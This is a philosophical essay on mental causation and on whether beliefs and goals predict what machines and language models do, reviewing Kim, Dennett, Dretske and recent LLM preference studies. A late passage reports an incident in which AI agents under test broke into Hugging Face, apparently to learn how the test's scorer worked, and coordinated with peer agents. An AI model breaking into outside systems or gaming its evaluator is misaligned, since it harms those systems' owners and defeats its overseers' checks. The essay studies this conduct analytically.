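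Kim thought the causal exclusion problem arises without any elaborate theory of the mind. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) quotes him as saying that it arises from "the very notion of causal explanation". Several replies to Kim therefore start by asking what a cause is.

### What makes Sophie peck

Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet card and pecks at it. The card's being scarlet is enough to make it red and enough to make Sophie peck, so by Kim's reasoning she pecks because it is scarlet, not because it is red.

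That seems to be the wrong way round. If the card hadn't been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked. If it hadn't been red, she wouldn't have. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, develop this thought into a reply to Kim by treating causes as difference-makers. As List states the idea for people, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two things are true:

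1. Without that state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, the person would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

For Sophie, red passes both tests and scarlet fails the first. Another pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet. For her, scarlet passes both tests and red fails the second, since she ignores a crimson card. List and Menzies therefore hold that Kim's exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others. Sometimes the principle even lets a higher-level difference-maker exclude the physical detail beneath it.

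We can apply both tests to a machine. Suppose the delivery robot has a goal setting, which is either "speed" or "battery". The left path is quicker but steeper, so the robot goes left when the setting is "speed" and right when it is "battery". The robot stores the setting as a voltage, and anything above 1 volt counts as "speed". Today the voltage is 1.63, and the robot goes left.

The goal passes both tests. With the other setting, the robot would have gone right. With the goal set to "speed", it would still have gone left if its wheels had been a little dustier or the voltage a little lower. The exact voltage fails the first test, because if it hadn't been 1.63 it would probably have been 1.62 or 1.64, and the robot would still have gone left.

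If the circuit develops a fault and sends the robot left only when the voltage is above 1.6, a robot set to "speed" at 1.5 volts would now go right, so the goal fails the second test. The robot's turn depends on whether the voltage is above 1.6, and we have to explain it physically. The same problem arises for the hiker at the fork, whose direction depended on a few ions.

List also describes the goal as a control variable, a quantity we can change to produce systematic changes in something else. An engineer who switches the setting to "battery" changes what the robot does at every fork where speed and battery favour different paths. Changing a voltage from 1.63 to 1.64 volts has no similar effect. Similarly, List thinks we usually influence people more effectively by giving them information and incentives than by interfering with their brains.

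### Too low or too high

The philosopher James Woodward has defended a similar view. His *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008) discusses Kim's argument using an interventionist account of causation, on which *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* from outside would change *Y*. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he explains that "red" is better than "scarlet" because it represents more fully what Sophie's pecking depends on. *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, a chapter on Menzies's work, reports that Woodward and Menzies disagree about whether this kind of fit belongs in an account of what causation is.

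Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach favours explanations at the wrong level, either too detailed or too general to tell us much. For example, suppose that Sophie's trainer has only two cards, one scarlet and one blue. Changing from scarlet to blue stops the pecking every time, so on Woodward's approach "scarlet" explains the pecking as well as "red" does. If we instead require the cause to cover every way to make her peck, we may end up with "a red card, or an electrode in the right part of her brain, or something else that works".

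The robot's voltage raises the same difficulty. If we compare 1.63 volts only with 0.4 volts, the exact voltage predicts the turn as well as the goal does. The goal is the better predictor only when we consider the other voltages that would also count as "speed". Engineers have a good reason to consider those, since voltages drift in normal use, but this reason comes from what can happen to robots rather than from the definition of a cause.

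Kim's defenders could also say that a real cause produces its effect, as a push produces motion, and doesn't just make a difference to it. In that sense, the charges in the circuit move the wheels, not the goal. But this would also mean that the card's redness doesn't make Sophie peck and a "Free Lunch" sign doesn't draw a crowd. The philosopher Helen Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of higher-level causes succeeds, and says she would bet on Woodward's.

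Neither counterfactual test rules out the perverse description, in which the robot hates speed and always does what it likes least. The tests show that the robot's behaviour depends on the setting, but we can call the setting a desire for speed only if we assume that the robot is rational.

### Evidence of agency

Dennett held in *True Believers* that any system we can predict well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". List thinks many people will find this too dependent on the interpreter, so he proposes a realist amendment. On his version, the success of the stance is evidence that a system is an agent, but it isn't what makes the system an agent. Similarly, he says, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive, but the ability to drive doesn't consist in having a licence.

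List's amendment allows for mistakes that Dennett's definition rules out. A system may be easy to predict as an agent without being one, just as somebody may have a driving licence and be unable to drive. The amendment also means that List needs some account of what agency is, apart from the evidence for it. His requirement that beliefs and goals make a difference to action is part of that account, and it lets us look for evidence inside the system as well as in its behaviour.

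### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that would mislead anyone who relied on behaviour. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores them all. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. It continues in the same way until the hour is over.

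We could predict the machine's replies by asking what a sensible speaker would say, but Block concluded that the machine would have about as much intelligence as a toaster. The thinking behind its replies happened earlier, when the programmers wrote them. So we could correctly explain the replies by the programmers' beliefs and goals, but not by the machine's.

Nobody could build this machine, because it would need too many entries. If a person has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the machine needs an entry for each of 10⁶⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the Sun. Dennett makes the related point in *True Believers* that small increases in what a system has to handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a system as compact as a brain must use some general and economical principles to cope with so many situations.

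Block replied that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was asking what intelligence is. That is a fair answer to Dennett's definition, but it does little to weaken List's amendment. If no physically possible table could hold a sustained conversation, then holding one is good evidence that a system isn't a table. Success at a small task is weaker evidence, because tables for some small tasks do exist. Chess programmers have worked out and stored the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer, so a program can play these positions perfectly by looking them up.

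A chess machine on Block's model, which stores a reply to every possible sequence of moves, would fail the difference-making tests. Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, and the machine has a separate entry for each order, so altering one entry leaves the others unchanged. No single state of the machine serves as the belief that White has a queen on d5. An ordinary chess program keeps one record of the board, and if we move the queen in that record, every later calculation uses the new square. Block's machine also has no stored goal that we could switch from winning to losing. To make it play to lose, somebody would have to rewrite its replies one by one.

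### Whose meaning is it?

John Searle's criticism would apply to the ordinary chess program too. He distinguished the original or intrinsic intentionality of human thoughts from the derived intentionality of words and machines. The marks on a shopping list are about milk only because somebody uses them that way.

Keshet follows Searle and gives the example of a thermometer that wrongly displays 22°C. The thermometer is malfunctioning, he says, but it isn't mistaken. Somebody who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, because the thought means something to that person. On this view, the 40 in the robot's memory is about seconds only because an engineer decided it would be.

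Dennett replied in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), an essay in *The Intentional Stance*. He describes a drinks machine that enters a particular state when somebody inserts an American quarter. Its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and metal puts it into the same state. The state used to mean "quarter", so entering it in response to a Panamanian coin would have been an error. Now that the machine's job is to accept Panamanian coins, the same response is correct. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what the state means depends on what the machine is for.

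Dennett thinks human intentionality is derived, just as a machine's is. Suppose you want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to protect your capsule until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other robots, all without your advice. Searle would have to call its goals derived, because they come from yours. But natural selection built us in much the same way, as machines that preserve our genes. If being built for a purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too, and Dennett sees no need for any other kind.

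This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a machine's goals can't be its own because an engineer supplied them, but it leaves a difference between the robot and the thermometer. The thermometer's display guides what people do but doesn't affect what the thermometer does, whereas the robot uses its estimate of 40 seconds to steer. Keshet could accept this and still insist that the estimate means nothing *to* the robot. If he means that the robot doesn't experience the estimate's meaning, the disagreement is now about consciousness rather than choice, and testing the estimate's effects won't settle it.

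### Meaning that does some work

Fred Dretske set a requirement that is harder for a machine to meet than Dennett's and easier to check than Searle's. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he points out that something meaningful can have effects that don't depend on its meaning. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken even if the words she sang had meant something else.

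The robot's goal setting might be like the soprano's words. We showed that the setting affects the robot's direction, but not that its meaning does. Dretske requires a state's meaning to help explain what the state does, and he argues that learning can bring this about. An internal state first indicates some condition in the world, and the animal then learns to act on the state because it indicates that condition. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the condition and can misrepresent it.

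On this account, physical explanations don't compete with explanations by meaning, because the two explain different things. Nerve signals explain why the animal moves now. The state's meaning explains why the animal is organised so that this state produces this movement. Philosophers call this a dual explanandum strategy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* lists it among the answers to Kim.

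A thermostat doesn't meet Dretske's requirement. Its metal strip switches the heating because the strip's shape indicates the temperature, but an engineer connected the strip knowing this, and the thermostat itself learned nothing. The delivery robot's hand-written program fails to meet the requirement for the same reason.

A robot that learns from rewards may do better. Suppose a new robot has one sensor for damp air and another for noise from a nearby school. At first, neither affects its steering. The robot keeps a number *w* for each sensor, which starts at 0 and is added to the score of the left path whenever that sensor is active. After each such trip along the left path, training changes the number to

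*w* + 0.1 × (*r* − *w*)

where the reward *r* is 1 if the robot gets through and −1 if it gets stuck in a flood. If the path always floods in damp weather, the number for the damp sensor falls to about −0.65 after ten trips. If floods are equally common on noisy and quiet days, and half of the noisy trips end in one, the number for the noise sensor stays near 0.

The damp sensor now tends to send the robot right because damp air came with floods. If the sensor had indicated something harmless, training would have given it no influence. This is close to what Dretske asked for. It is still unclear whether the sensor's state means "flood", "damp air" or only "going left will be bad", since training would have had the same effect under any of these readings.

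Patrick Butlin argues in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023) that artificial systems trained by reinforcement can satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks systems that also use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. Our robot doesn't do this. If somebody installs a pump on the left path, the robot will keep going right when its sensor detects damp, until it has made enough dry trips to change its number. A robot that stored the prediction "damp weather floods the left path" could combine it with news of the pump and go left the same day.

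Dretske's demand also makes a state's meaning depend on its history. Suppose a manufacturer copies the trained numbers into a thousand new robots that have never seen a flood. It seems natural to say that the first robot's learning explains their behaviour too. But if a power surge put the same numbers into an untrained robot, that robot would steer the same way, even though on Dretske's account its damp sensor would have no such meaning. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, argues that we shouldn't conclude that meaning explains nothing just because a state could have had the same effects without it.

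An engineer can ignore the robot's history when predicting what it will do if the weather changes, but needs to know about past floods to explain why it avoids a dry path.

### From as-if to causal

To say that a system behaves as if it had a goal commits us to nothing about its insides. A causal account adds claims that we could test by opening the system and changing something:

1. The system contains a state that corresponds to the goal, and others that correspond to its beliefs. We can identify them without relying only on the behaviour that we want to explain.
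2. The system uses the same states in many different choices, as a chess program uses one record of the board.
3. If we change one of these states and leave the rest alone, the system acts as the choice model predicts, including in situations that we haven't tried before.
4. If we change the physical details without changing the state, the system acts as before.

Dretske would add that the states acquired their influence through learning, because of what they indicated. The other four claims are only about how the system works now.

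The robot with the "speed" setting satisfies all four. So does a thermostat, in a small way. Its dial position is a single state corresponding to a target temperature. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 22 changes what the thermostat does across a range of room temperatures, and it doesn't matter whether the dial is brass or plastic. The thermostat's "goal" is therefore a real cause of what the heating does, though we can explain everything about the thermostat without calling it a goal. Describing a large neural network by its goals, by contrast, may save us a great deal of work, but nobody has identified which of its internal states correspond to those goals.

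## Do beliefs and goals predict what language models do?

We can test whether beliefs and goals predict what a language model writes even if we don't know where in the network to look for them. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply to objections like Keshet's. They think it is an empirical question whether training to predict tokens has given a model beliefs.

A process can produce beliefs without selecting for them directly, as natural selection did. It favoured animals that left more offspring, and true beliefs about food and predators often helped them do so. Similarly, a language model will predict the next line of a railway timetable better if something inside it accurately tracks when the trains leave. But training might instead produce many shallow tricks that work nearly as well.

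### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for beliefs in behaviour alone. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, that degree of belief should affect everything it writes about the patient. Smolin and Wilder therefore try to predict many different answers from a single number that represents the degree of belief.

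Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social-science cases, it read about an experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

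Each case came with 16 questions:

| Question | Versions |
|---|---|
| State the probability as a number | 1 |
| Pick one of five descriptions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 1 |
| Pick one of five ranges of probability | 1 |
| Make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient | 1 |
| Make the decision, given a probability at which to say yes | 4 |
| Make the decision, given the relative costs of the two possible errors | 4 |
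| Accept or decline a bet | 4 |

The last 12 questions form matched sets of three. In the first question of one set, the model must screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In the second, missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, the model can take a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone who puts the probability at 30% and wants the best average result should say yes to all three. The bet, for example, is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. In another set, the threshold is one third and the bet gains only 2 points, so it is worth −0.1 points on average and the same person should say no to all three questions.

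### More belief, more yeses

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. It lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is sick. For each yes-or-no question, they assume that

logit *P*(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the odds. (For two options, this is the softmax formula in another form.) The numbers *α* and *β* belong to the question and stay the same for every patient, while *z* belongs to the patient and stays the same for every question.

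The ratio of *α* to *β* determines the belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and *β* determines how sharply the probability of yes changes around that point. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at *z* = 0.2. If *β* is 2, the model says yes 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and 88% of the time when *z* is 0.4. If *β* is 10, it almost never says yes at 0.1 and almost always does at 0.4.

Smolin and Wilder require *β* to be positive, so a higher *z* must make yes more likely on every question. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour. We could set *z* to 0.0110100110101, let each digit record one of the 13 yes-or-no answers, and "predict" them all perfectly. This is the triviality problem again, with a belief in place of a goal. The restriction rules out this encoding, because a small rise in *z* can change some of the recorded answers from yes to no. The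 restriction also has a basis in decision theory. If screening is more worthwhile for a sick patient than for a healthy one, a sensible agent should never become less inclined to screen as it becomes more confident that the patient is sick.

The stated probability also sets the scale of *z*. Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's numerical answers scatter around *z*, so that a *z* of 0.3 means roughly what a person would mean by 30%.

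### How good the predictions are

For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on about four fifths of the cases and kept the rest for testing. On the test cases, they worked out *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

They report two measures of success. Concordance is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, counting only pairs in which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

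For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and *R*² was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. Their answers tended to rise with *z*, but weakly and noisily, whereas the strongest models came close to answering yes above a fixed value of *z* and no below it. Adding a second hidden number or letting the curves bend more freely made no detectable difference to the predictions.

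Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, in which they predicted answers to kinds of question they had left out of the fitting. They replaced the separate *α* and *β* for each decision with one shared pair, and took the threshold from the instruction. They fitted this version on two of the three framings and predicted the third. For example, they used a model's answers about thresholds and error costs to predict which bets it would accept. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the remaining one. For the most capable models, *R*² stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 even when both the framing and the domain were new. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly worse than in the original test.

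These transfers matter more than the high scores within one domain. A simple risk calculator that adds up points for age and diabetes and compares the total with a threshold would also give answers that depend on a single number, and few people would credit it with beliefs. But the calculator can't be applied to a game of Werewolf. If one rule about belief and thresholds covers patients, werewolves and experiments, it satisfies something like Bennett's unity condition, since separate mechanical rules for each domain would miss what the answers have in common. However, Smolin and Wilder didn't fit a mechanical rule to the same answers, so we don't know how much worse it would predict them.

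They did check whether *z* leaves out information that the model uses. If a model gives two patients the same *z* but tends to recommend screening for the one who is actually sick, its decision must draw on information that *z* doesn't contain. For highly capable models, this leftover information was small, averaging below 5% on the scale they used.

### When answers conflict

A model may state a probability of 60% and then decline a bet that pays 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder found an explanation for many such conflicts that still allows the model a coherent belief. The weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent decision, but their answers in both framings still rose with *z*. The models seem to have had a degree of belief that they didn't convert reliably into odds.

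People do this too, and someone who dislikes risk may have a good reason to decline a favourable bet. In the strongest models, these framing effects largely disappeared. For the best of them, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore nearly as good a way to learn what it believes about a patient as using all its other answers.

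However, the belief may change while the model reasons. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. The 30 cases gave 750 answers for each model in each domain. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which passage came before.

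For example, one passage might focus on a patient's age and another on his normal weight. Answers that follow the first might cluster around 30%, and answers that follow the second around 15%. Decisions made after one passage usually predicted the probabilities stated after the same passage better than those stated after a different one. But they still predicted the latter to some extent, so the separate runs had a good deal in common. People could therefore disagree about which entity holds the belief.

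### Somebody else's goals

The experiment mostly tests the belief half of a choice model, because the instructions supply the goal in 12 of the 13 decisions, as a threshold, a cost or a payoff. A language model that answers these well shows that it can combine its estimate with a goal it was given. In the remaining decision, the language model must decide for itself how to weigh a missed illness against an unnecessary test. The value of *z* at which it starts to recommend screening is the closest thing in the study to a goal of its own.

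Every case also involves a yes-or-no question that the model answers in one go. A number from 0 to 1 can represent a belief about a patient's illness, but it may not be able to represent a belief about why a program crashes. Smolin and Wilder say that researchers still need to find out whether beliefs predict behaviour in longer tasks. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

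### Choosing between outcomes

Researchers look for goals that nobody put in the instructions by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues report that language models have coherent value systems, which emerge as the models get larger. They asked 23 models to compare about 500 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or losing it.

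They then gave each outcome *i* an average utility *μᵢ* and an amount of noise *σᵢ*, and assumed that a model prefers *A* to *B* with probability

*P*(*A* over *B*) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the two utilities are 1 apart and the square root is also 1, the model should pick *A* 84% of the time. This is much like the economists' account of the commuter, with a different distribution for the noise.

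The method works if one set of utilities predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this test with seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the held-out choices.

Other researchers find that models' preferences are much less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) lists earlier work in which models' judgements changed with the order of the options or the wording of the question. Some models also had circular preferences. The paper proposes that these cycles, which are usually treated as errors, are a sign of several preference orderings within one model.

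For example, suppose a model ranks three outcomes *A*, *B*, *C* a third of the time, *B*, *C*, *A* another third, and *C*, *A*, *B* the rest. It will then pick *A* over *B* two times in three, *B* over *C* two times in three, and *C* over *A* two times in three. Each ranking is coherent, but together they produce a cycle of preferences that no single utility function can produce.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers combine the answers. Suppose a model always picks whichever of two countries the question mentions first. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 50% for each country, which looks like indifference, but the average hides the effect of order. We can count that effect as a failure of the preference or a fault in the measurement, depending on what we want to predict. Someone who will ask the question only once needs to know that the order affects the answer.

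### Changing the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation for the conflict in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They point out that Mazeika and colleagues checked their results by changing the language, capitalization, phrasing and labels, and by adding unrelated text. None of these changes gives the model a different task. Trhlik and colleagues asked models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared the results with choices made without such a setting.

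In one of their tests, models chose which of two countries had better "vibes", a more interesting culture, a higher life expectancy and so on. With Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rephrasing the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the sampling temperature in 8 of 150. Both sides can therefore be right about what they measured, because a model's choices may stay the same when the question is reworded but change when the task does.

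The same pattern appeared in a smaller version of the utility experiment, with 50 outcomes and five models. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. Nuclear war stayed near the bottom whatever the model was writing. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the finer comparisons were unstable. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when the task was a video script, and in none for the other tasks.

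The exchange rates between outcomes also varied across the five settings. An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, so if saving a life has a utility of 6 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 2, saving the life is worth three times as much as the money. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Anyone who reports how much a model values a human life therefore also has to report what the model was writing at the time.

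All five models shifted in the same way, leaning towards countries of the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North when they had no writing task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to the setting. In Smolin and Wilder's study, more capable models were more consistent, but those models had explicit goals to follow, while the five models here had to work out what the task called for.

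That suggests a model with one stable goal, such as giving users what they want, might choose different countries for different tasks. A travel writer may find Switzerland more interesting than Peru and still choose Peru for a video, because she thinks viewers would rather see it. Only her beliefs about what the job requires have changed. Trhlik and colleagues show that a single ranking of countries predicts a model's choices poorly across tasks, but they say they didn't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in what it infers about the user's expectations.

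Researchers have also found instability when they ask models for amounts or study one kind of choice more closely. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility in dollars can reproduce the numerical judgements that models make on behalf of a person whose tastes they have read about. This is a stricter test than asking for a consistent ranking, since someone can always prefer tea to coffee without being able to say by how many cents. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines choices between money now and more money later. Qwen3 models could answer a standard questionnaire about such choices, but the points at which their answers switched showed no stable rate of exchange between the present and the future.

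### Will a model work for what it prefers?

We expect a person's preferences to affect what she does, as well as to produce consistent answers to a survey. For example, she should try harder when an outcome she prefers is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in language models with essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that it was in a competition, and that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of other language models, which didn't know about the outcomes, then picked the better piece of work.

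| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first prompt led to better work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urging to do well or no urging | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the models' work, even though the models could clearly do better when urged to in the prompt. The models did respond to what the sponsor would pay for, since they did worse work when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we shouldn't take coherent choices between outcomes as evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings.

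A harmful cause made the models' work worse. That is hard to explain if, as a defender of the preferences might argue, the models didn't believe in the sponsor, unless training had taught them to react to any mention of harm. A simpler choice model, in which the goal is to give users what they ask for without helping to cause harm, fits most of the table. Urging a language model to do well is evidence that the user wants more, so the model writes longer and more elaborate text. A promise to save lives in one country rather than another gives it no information about the essay. I think this goal predicts the results better than the fitted utilities do, though Zhou and Ackerman didn't design the experiment to test it.

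A preference can still predict some behaviour without affecting effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Dennett's later standard requires "voluminous" predictions, and so far these preferences predict choices and advice better than task performance.

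### Why animals are easier

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why beliefs and goals are harder to assign to language models than to animals. Like Dennett, they count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps us predict what it does. They picture beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing any two helps us work out the third.

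We usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, such as to eat, escape, fight or mate. So if a dog goes to the cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. One obvious candidate is doing well at the training task, which Smith and colleagues compare to saying that every animal wants to spread its genes. Spreading genes may explain how the animal came to be as it is, but the animal doesn't think about it.

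A model's beliefs also change more easily with its surroundings. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They also gave Gemini far-fetched roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and it almost always went back to being Gemini when they said it could stop role-playing. They think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, whereas the far-fetched roles only got it to role-play. If so, a researcher who learns what a model believes in one conversation can't assume that it believes the same in the next.

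Finally, an animal's actions are separate from its signals. If a man says the ice is safe but then walks around the pond, we trust what he does over what he says. A model in an ordinary conversation only writes, so when it contradicts itself, there is no separate action to show which sentence reflects its belief.

Smolin and Wilder's method avoids one of these difficulties. Their instructions give the model its goal, so only its belief is unknown, and they can infer that from its decisions. But the model only writes these decisions, such as "Recommend screening for CKD", and doesn't carry them out, so they are text just as its stated probabilities are. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use software tools, since these have more opportunities to act in ways that contradict their statements.

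Tools don't remove the problem, because a simple habit can look like a plan. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can run many more variations of this kind with language models than with a dog.

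### The answers or the scorer?

Identifying an AI system's goal can matter a great deal, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, could exploit flaws in programs. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

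The two goals are easy to confuse because both lead an agent to files about the test. Those files might contain answers as well as clues about the scorer, and an agent that wanted to pass could use either. What the agents already had is therefore better evidence of their goal than where they looked.

They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't obtained the answer in the intended way. Many of them couldn't obtain it that way because their tasks were faulty. An agent in that position has no use for another copy of the answer and would gain a lot from learning how to satisfy the scorer.

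As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up this check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they had. An observer who knew this and assumed that the agents did too would have expected them to hand in their answers and stop. Predicting what they did requires attributing a false belief to them. Light travelling to a coin can't be mistaken about where the coin is, so a choice model adds something here that it doesn't add for light.

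To separate the two goals more firmly, one could change one thing at a time and run the test again:

| Change | An agent that wants the answers | An agent that wants to understand the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| It receives the answers at the start | Stops looking | Keeps looking |
| It receives the scorer's code at the start | Keeps looking | Stops looking |
| It finds files with answers but nothing about the scorer | Takes them and stops | Moves on |

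If an agent that only wants to pass learned that the scorer checked nothing except the answer, it would submit the answer and stop investigating the scorer, whereas an agent that was curious about the scorer for its own sake would keep investigating it.

Some of the agents risked failing their own tests by running experiments to get information for the others. METR thinks they had a general inclination to help their peers. It also notes that they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and a researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. One could test whether the agents were obeying instructions by giving a model the same request from another agent and from a source it had no reason to obey.

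METR couldn't run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut off access to it. It had the agents' written reasoning, which is useful evidence but may leave out what caused their actions. There was also far too much of it for people to read, so METR used other AI agents to analyse over a thousand transcripts. It warns that these analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. An analyst that does this is likely to attribute reasons to behaviour that was only habit.

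The agents' training could provide separate evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. If earlier versions were rewarded for fooling scorers in unrelated tasks, that would support METR's reading. If they were rewarded for finding leaked answers, we would have more reason to suspect that the agents were still looking for answers they no longer needed.

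## What part of a language model would be doing the choosing?

Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on one trained network, but only some of them joined the break-in. So before we ask what "the model" wanted, we have to decide what "the model" refers to. This is easy with a mouse, because everything it sees, wants and does belongs to one animal. The intentional stance involves attributing to a system the beliefs its experience has made available, so we need to know whose experience counts. The beliefs and desires must also belong to the same agent, since we can't predict an act from one person's beliefs and another person's desires.

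Suppose a clinic instructs a network to speak as a cautious doctor, and a games company instructs the same network to speak as a reckless gambler. A customer of each asks about a knee operation that helps six patients in ten and leaves one in ten worse off. The doctor suggests trying physiotherapy first, and the gambler says to book the operation today. We could attribute these choices to the network, the individual conversation, the character, or a larger system that adds memory and tools. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call the question of which to pick the individuation problem. They point out that it also arises for people who regard a model's beliefs as a useful fiction.

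### The network

Training sets the network's weights, which store whatever the doctor and the gambler know about knees. To predict whether either of them can list the knee's ligaments, we usually only need to know which network they run on.

Knowing which network is running doesn't help us predict whether it will recommend the operation in a given conversation. If half of its conversations are with the clinic's customers, we can predict that it will recommend the operation half the time, but for any one conversation we can do no better than toss a coin. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas traces this kind of inconsistency to the training text, which came from many authors with different beliefs. No single set of beliefs governs the network's output at the start, and the text so far narrows down what its hypothetical author would think.

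We predict the network's replies mostly from the character's goals. We could say that the network wants to play whatever part its instructions describe, and this fits both conversations, but we would still have to work out what a cautious doctor or a reckless gambler would say.

### One conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He rejects the network as the thing we talk to, partly because its behaviour varies so much. He credits the virtual entity with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether it has real ones.

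The hardware is a poor candidate because one chip may process the doctor's conversation and the gambler's at the same time, while the doctor's successive replies may come from computers in New York, Texas and California. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison of the virtual entity to an online shopping cart. The cart also depends on computers around the world, yet customers can put things in it and find them there later.

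Treating the conversation as the agent helps us predict what it will take into account. If a patient mentions that she is allergic to penicillin, later replies in that conversation can use the fact, but replies in other conversations can't unless memory has been added. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, a model's estimates depended partly on the reasoning that came before them, which also favours treating something narrower than the network as the agent.

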